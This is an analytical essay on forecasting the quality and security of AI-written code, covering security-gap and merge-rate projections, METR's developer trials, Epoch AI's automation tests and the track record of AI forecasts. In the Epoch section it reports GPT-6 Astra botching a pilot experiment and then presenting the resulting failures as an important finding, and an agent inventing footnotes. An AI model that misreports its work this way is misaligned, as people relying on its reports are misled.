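For agents working on real projects, the forecast depends more on what is extrapolated than on which curve is used. On Endor Labs' tests in Claude Code, the gap fell from 0.60 with Opus 4.5 to 0.50 with Fable 5.1, about ten months later. If that decline continued exponentially, the gap would be 0.31 at the end of 2028 and 0.20 at the end of 2030.

Over the same ten months, the share of working solutions that were secure rose from 12% to 42%. Extending a log-odds fit to the end of 2028 puts that share at about 98.5%. If 95% of all solutions worked by then, only about 1.4% of all solutions would work but be insecure.

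Both calculations use the same two test runs. They give different results because Fable 5.1 solved many more tasks, which kept the gap wide. That effect must shrink as functional scores approach 100%, so the first projection is probably too pessimistic. The second assumes that the gains of an unusually fast ten months, which came partly from a switch from one product line to another, will be repeated almost three times. A plausible figure lies between the two, but there is too little data to say where.

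### When merge rates would match human ones

The five models METR tested had an average merge rate of about 22% and a midpoint release date of April 2025. Their merge rate rose by roughly 13 points a year before adjustment, and the rate for human patches was 68%. The table extends the models' average and yearly rise in different ways. The 50% ceiling in the third row is an invented figure, used to show what happens if models remain unable to make some kinds of change.

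| Curve | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Matches the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 70% | 96% | Late 2028 |
| Log-odds | 83% | 96% | Late 2027 |
| Plateau at 50% | 45% | 48% | Never |
| Constant | 22% | 22% | Never |

The log-odds curve reaches the human rate first because it is steepest at 50%. An acceptance rate that starts at 22% therefore rises increasingly fast until it reaches 50%, then slows. The straight line rises at a constant rate and would predict that maintainers accept more than 100% of patches by 2032.

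The constant had the lowest error when a critic compared curves on these data, but the data end in September 2025. FrontierCode's newer results make the constant hard to defend as a forecast, since scores in the Opus line doubled between February and October 2026. Extending that rise in log-odds gives about 98% by the end of 2028, and extending it in a straight line passes 100% in late 2027. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell when models would match human developers. The harder tasks in version 2.0 lowered every model's score, so a high score on version 1.1 in 2028 might reflect outdated tasks more than what maintainers would accept.

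Sampling error in the human merge rate widens the range further. The straight-line trend would reach parity in late 2027 if the true human rate is 55%, and in late 2029 if it is 81%.

### What general capability says about quality

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024.

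Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index. If the top score keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best model at the end of 2028 would be about as far ahead of Astra as Astra is ahead of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the end of 2030, the lead would be about as large as Astra's lead over LLaMA-33B, a model from early 2023 that few people would now use for programming. These comparisons are approximate, partly because Epoch AI has since changed the index's statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

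The security gap hasn't narrowed steadily as the index rose, as it should have if general capability were enough to make code secure. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the index rose 21 points and the gap fell by two thirds. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the index rose another 11 points and the gap didn't narrow. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these results make it risky to predict secure code from a rising index.

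Work that requires judgement shows a similar lag. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard expected of an employee. Deciding whether a change will make a codebase harder to maintain also requires judgement and is slow to check, so maintainability could trail the horizon trend for years.

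### Faster research at the developers

All the projections so far assume that the pace of AI research stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks its staff spent at the company, suggests that it may not. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

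The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

If security nevertheless improved 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI's average since GPT-4o, the exponential curve would cross 0.05 in late 2027 instead of late 2028, and the gap would be about 0.02 by the end of 2028. At 1.4 times the pace, the curve would cross in spring 2028. But if the flat line since GPT-5 is right, a multiplier has no effect because there is no improvement to speed up. Faster research improves quality only if developers direct it at quality or if quality rises with general capability.

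The speed-up could also compound. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, every fixed doubling time in this section would be too long.

### Limits on computing power and development

AI developers need computing power to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, a fast pace, but slower than in 2023. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, and that growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up at Anthropic.

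Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes more narrowly that a twofold speed-up has already happened without compute limiting it, which rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. But Davidson thinks compute could still become the limit later, especially if some new methods only work at a larger scale than developers have yet reached.

A slowdown after 2027 would lower the projection for 2028 modestly and the one for 2030 much more. If horizons double every 129 days until the end of 2027 and then every 196 days, the projected horizon falls from 3,600 hours to 1,800 for the end of 2028, and from 180,000 hours to 24,000 for the end of 2030.

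Governments or developers could also slow development on purpose. The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 was too short to show up in any trend, but a one-year halt would lower the fast projection for the end of 2028 to about 500 hours, almost the same as the slow projection.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI drives progress at twice the earlier pace, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. This makes a deliberate slowdown a real possibility, but forecasters have no date for one to include in their projections.

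Code quality could keep improving even if work on more capable models stopped. Developers could still train existing models against known weaknesses, add checks to their agents and make library defaults safer. They might even put more effort into this if they had no new flagship model to prepare. Policy limits would therefore affect time horizons much more than the security gap.

### Slow and fast projections

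The table applies the slow and fast cases to each criterion, assuming no further speed-up or pause. Each cell gives the projection for the end of 2028, then the end of 2030. The field criterion has no usable trend because live records mix models and tasks. Its fast case therefore uses the failure rate on a 20-minute task from the time-horizon curve.

| Criterion | Slow | Fast | What the slow case assumes | What the fast case assumes |
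|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security gap below 0.05, OpenAI | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.02 | The standstill since GPT-5 continues | The average pace since GPT-4o returns |
| Security gap below 0.05, Google | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.09, 0.04 | Google keeps to its own trend | Google matches OpenAI's average pace |
| Security gap below 0.05, agents on real projects | 0.31, 0.20 | 0.01, below 0.01 | The gap itself keeps shrinking at its 2026 pace | The secure share of working solutions keeps rising at its 2026 pace |
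| Merge rate equal to the human 68% | 22%, 22% | 83%, 96% | Merge rates stay at their 2024–2025 average | Merge rates follow a log-odds curve |
| No excess defects or reverts in the field | No change from 2026 | Failures 96% lower, then over 99% lower | Harder work and lighter review cancel out the gains | Gains on METR's tasks carry over to everyday work of constant difficulty |

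## How past forecasts of AI coding have turned out

The slow and fast projections are far apart, and the record of earlier forecasts helps show how much to trust either. Most of those forecasts were about benchmark scores, the length of task an agent can finish, how much AI speeds programmers up, and what share of code it writes. Few were about code quality.

### Benchmark scores and task length

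Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
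| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were too optimistic on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which is the closest to everyday programming. Their median forecast was 7 points too high. Many of them correctly reasoned that developers would train hard for it and that scores usually climb fast once they start to move. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecaster expected a single model to do better than all of them combined. Design flaws in the benchmark, which later led OpenAI to abandon it, may explain some of the shortfall.

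*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the same mistake. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

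That 65% depends on choices made by the forecasters, who graded their own predictions. They averaged across categories because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The result for time horizons depends on which forecast is graded. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

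Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been wrong in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, published new forecasts in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of just under five hours.

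Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours the next month. In March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the January forecasts already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, though only four reliably.

The January median was almost certainly too low, since GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long by September. The March guess could still turn out too high. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in mid-September, it will reach about 80 hours by the end of the year. That is more than three times the January median, though METR's measurements at this length are too rough to distinguish 80 hours from 100.

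Cotra also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, but the forecast was too low, like the one on time horizons.

Whether forecasters look too optimistic or too cautious depends on when their forecasts are checked. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that progress had been slower than it predicted. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress.

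### The trial that nobody predicted

METR's trial in early 2025 tested forecasts of how much time AI would save in practice. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR's original paper, economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, machine-learning experts predicted 38% less, and the developers themselves predicted 24% less.

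The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Both expert groups had therefore been wrong about the direction of the effect. So were the developers, who still believed after finishing that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

This result also explains one of *AI 2027*'s misses. Before the trial came out, *AI 2027* had estimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had originally thought it was at the start of that year. The forecast was too high mainly because its starting value was too high.

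METR (2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less to 9% more for the ten, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits).

METR thinks the true savings were larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

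A study will underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others of the same length. The average saving is 24%, but the study will measure 10% if the developer withholds those two tasks.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, though METR calls the data very weak evidence of how much. Machine-learning experts had predicted a 38% speedup for early 2025, which is at the optimistic end of the interval for the original ten developers later that year. The experts may have been early by about a year, a smaller mistake than the first trial suggested.

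Time saved is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. Some participants told METR that their finished work differed when they used AI, for instance in the quality of the code or the number of tests they wrote. A task that takes 18% less time but produces code that is harder to change could require more work in the end, which the study could not measure.

### Ninety percent of which code?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about AI coding. He said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. Programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, he said. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives the full wording.

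The phrase "the code" could mean all the world's code or only Anthropic's. In September 2025, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took it to mean developers' work in general and concluded that the prediction hadn't come true. The following month, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then qualified this to "on many teams".

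Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed even about Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged there, and 90% only on a minority of teams. AI's share would have been closer to 90% if the count had covered all useful code, including throwaway scripts, but few people would include those when asking how much a programmer has written.

The figures for early 2026 are higher:

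| Whose code | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 50% of merged lines (Redwood Research's estimate) | "Pretty much 100%" (an Anthropic manager) |
| Google | Between 29% and 69% | 69% of new code of known origin |
| Public projects on GitHub | No reliable count | About 4% of commits written by Claude Code alone |

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made the claim of "pretty much 100%" in a post that Fortune (2026) reported at the end of January. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic reached 90% no more than about four months late, and the looser twelve-month forecast came true there. But it is an informal statement by someone who sells the product, and it doesn't define what was counted. Redwood Research had asked for such a definition after Amodei's earlier claims. For the industry as a whole, the forecast was wrong at both six and twelve months.

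In an online discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one participant scored Amodei's forecast as false, arguing that lines of code are irrelevant because a trivial script can produce any number of them. Another replied that lines are the natural way to measure an amount of code. Both could be right, since Amodei's words most naturally refer to lines, but a line count is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

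These forecasts are even less informative about code quality. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. This wouldn't require merged code to be much worse, as one reader claimed, because a team can merge sound code for features that nobody would have paid a person to write.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

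Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work to the standards it expects of its staff. Anson Ho, a researcher there, began the tests in February 2026 with three tasks, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The models failed all three, and Ho predicted when they would succeed on the first try.

| Task | What went wrong | By end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
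| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | It worked, but its results were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | It had so many small errors that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | The agent invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The first task shows, on a small scale, the general problem with AI-written code. Claude Code quickly built a page that looked finished, but its numbers differed from the real model's. Someone who didn't know the model would have had no reason to doubt them.

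By October, Epoch AI had expanded the test to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only at 100%, and if an employee had submitted any of these results, it would have rejected the work or sent it back. Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard.

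In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work in, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report, which is why 65% isn't two-thirds of the way to being useful.

Small gains also compound across criteria, as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that independently meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts, but at 95% it will do so in about 60%. AI-written code could therefore quickly become practical to use after a long period in which nearly every attempt needs repair.

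Epoch AI's choice of tasks is also part of why no model met the standard. It had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail the test that remains.

Ho's forecasts look reasonable so far, but they have barely been tested. If the three tasks are independent, Ho's odds imply a 77% chance that none will be done by the end of 2026. A more optimistic forecaster who gave each task a 30% chance would still see a 34% chance of that outcome. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test.

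### Forecasts about quality itself

People rarely make dated forecasts of how good AI-written code will be. AI Digest's 2025 survey had no questions about security holes or maintainability, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the next survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, speed-up and public opinion.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, came closest in January 2026, when he predicted that within a year it would become undeniable that language models write good code. He also expected a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, meaning a serious security failure after a long run of unsafe habits that had seemed harmless. Both forecasts run until January 2027. He gave no test for either, so someone looking at the newest models' merge rates could call the first one true, while a maintainer who closes AI pull requests on sight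 could call it false.

Willison's third forecast was that somebody would build a web browser mainly with AI within three years. It is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on whether the code is good. By March, Cotra was already citing a browser among the large projects that agents had completed, imperfectly but better than most people had expected. If an imperfect browser counts, the forecast came true well before the three years were up.

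Predictions of a plateau are hard to test because they have no end date. Veracode's view is that more training data won't fix the hardest security flaws. This implies that scores on those flaws will stay low, but not how low or for how long. Scores on Veracode's own test have been flat for a year, which fits the prediction, but scores on other security tests have risen. Warnings that defects will multiply usually don't specify whether they mean defects per change or in total.

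So there is no scored record of forecasts for any of the three criteria, and we have to use forecasts about capability and practical effect instead.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on practical effect?

A common belief is that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness. Cotra made a point of reporting the reverse for 2025, with forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The scored forecasts about coding and its effects don't fit either rule:

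| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September | Too low |
| Time saved by early-2025 AI (machine-learning experts) | 38% | 19% lost | Too high |
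| 90% of Anthropic's code (Amodei) | By September 2025 | By January 2026, if Cherny is right | Too early |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| Revenue of three developers, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |

Forecasts of benchmark progress have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much it would help its users. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. But even a forecast of threefold growth from the $6.4 billion the companies were actually earning at the end of 2024 would have given only $19 billion.

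Revenue is weak evidence about quality because customers pay for tools they expect to be useful, and they can be wrong. The developers in METR's trial believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Forecasts about time saved and about work good enough to use are the most relevant to quality. In these, the optimists expected progress too soon, Amodei by several months and the experts who made predictions about METR's trial by perhaps a year.

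Eight forecasts are too few to establish a rule, especially since they aren't independent. The two about SWE-bench Verified failed for the same reason, as did the two about revenue.

### Which forecasts get scored

Famous forecasts do worse than ordinary ones. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, including Amodei's, which it counts as a miss. Of its 12 predictions, five had come due by August 2026 and one had come true. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of its own, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partly right ones get half credit.

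The ledger's 20% success rate doesn't show that AI forecasts are usually wrong. Only one of its five predictions came true, and with so few predictions the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Also, predictions usually attract attention by being extreme, like the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, so a list of well-known predictions will include many that were unlikely from the start.

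Even a large record of hits and misses doesn't show how confident the forecasters were. If someone gives ten events a 30% chance each and three happen, they have forecast well, even though the other seven would count as misses. Cotra's percentiles and Ho's dated odds can be checked this way, but only after the outcomes of many more of them are known.

### What people now expect by 2028 and 2030

Most current forecasts are about when AI will take over AI research, which largely consists of writing and running code. These forecasts have changed a great deal this year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

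In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the same group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most optimistic of them, had given such a system only even odds of arriving before 2029.

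Others are more cautious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice the previous estimate. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to equal the top AI researchers in about two years and the top experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

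Forecasters' track records offer little help in choosing between their short and long timelines. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the one-year questions as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by a decade about when AI will outperform humans at everything.

Forecasters also disagree about which measure to extrapolate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) distrust time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether horizon growth will keep accelerating. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every year, they will be twice as fast after one year and three times as fast after two. But the starting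 speed-up is hard to measure, as METR's second trial shows.

None of these forecasts is about code quality, but some have implications for it. If a company could do without its engineers, its AI would have to keep a large codebase working for years, which would be strong evidence that AI-written code is maintainable. It would be weaker evidence that the code is secure, since a company can run for a long time on code with undiscovered holes. Redwood Research also distinguishes what AI can do from what it can do reliably. For large programming tasks that are easy to check, it expects a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

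### How far to trust a two-year or four-year forecast

AI systems have become good forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists comparisons on the forecasting site Metaculus in which professional forecasters beat AI systems by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

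Those questions resolved within months. The series began in 2024, so no four-year forecast from it, by an AI system or a professional, has been scored. An AI system asked about code quality in 2030 will give an answer about as good as a professional's, but nobody has measured how good professionals' forecasts are that far ahead.

One rough approach is to apply past errors in pace to the dates in question. *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions came true at about 65% of the expected pace. At the other extreme, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as Cotra had predicted, or somewhat less if the new method of calculation added a few points. If a trend in December 2026 points to a criterion being met on a certain date, the same errors would move it as follows:

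| Projected date | At 1.5 times the expected pace | At 65% of the expected pace |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| End of 2030 | Summer 2029 | Early 2033 |

Slower progress than expected delays a date by much more than faster progress brings it forward. A criterion that the trend puts at the end of 2028 might be met eight months early or more than a year late, but either way it would be met by the end of 2030. One projected for the end of 2030 could be met more than two years late. These ranges allow only for errors in speed, and if a trend has already stalled, as OpenAI's security gap may have, adjusting its pace won't give the right date.
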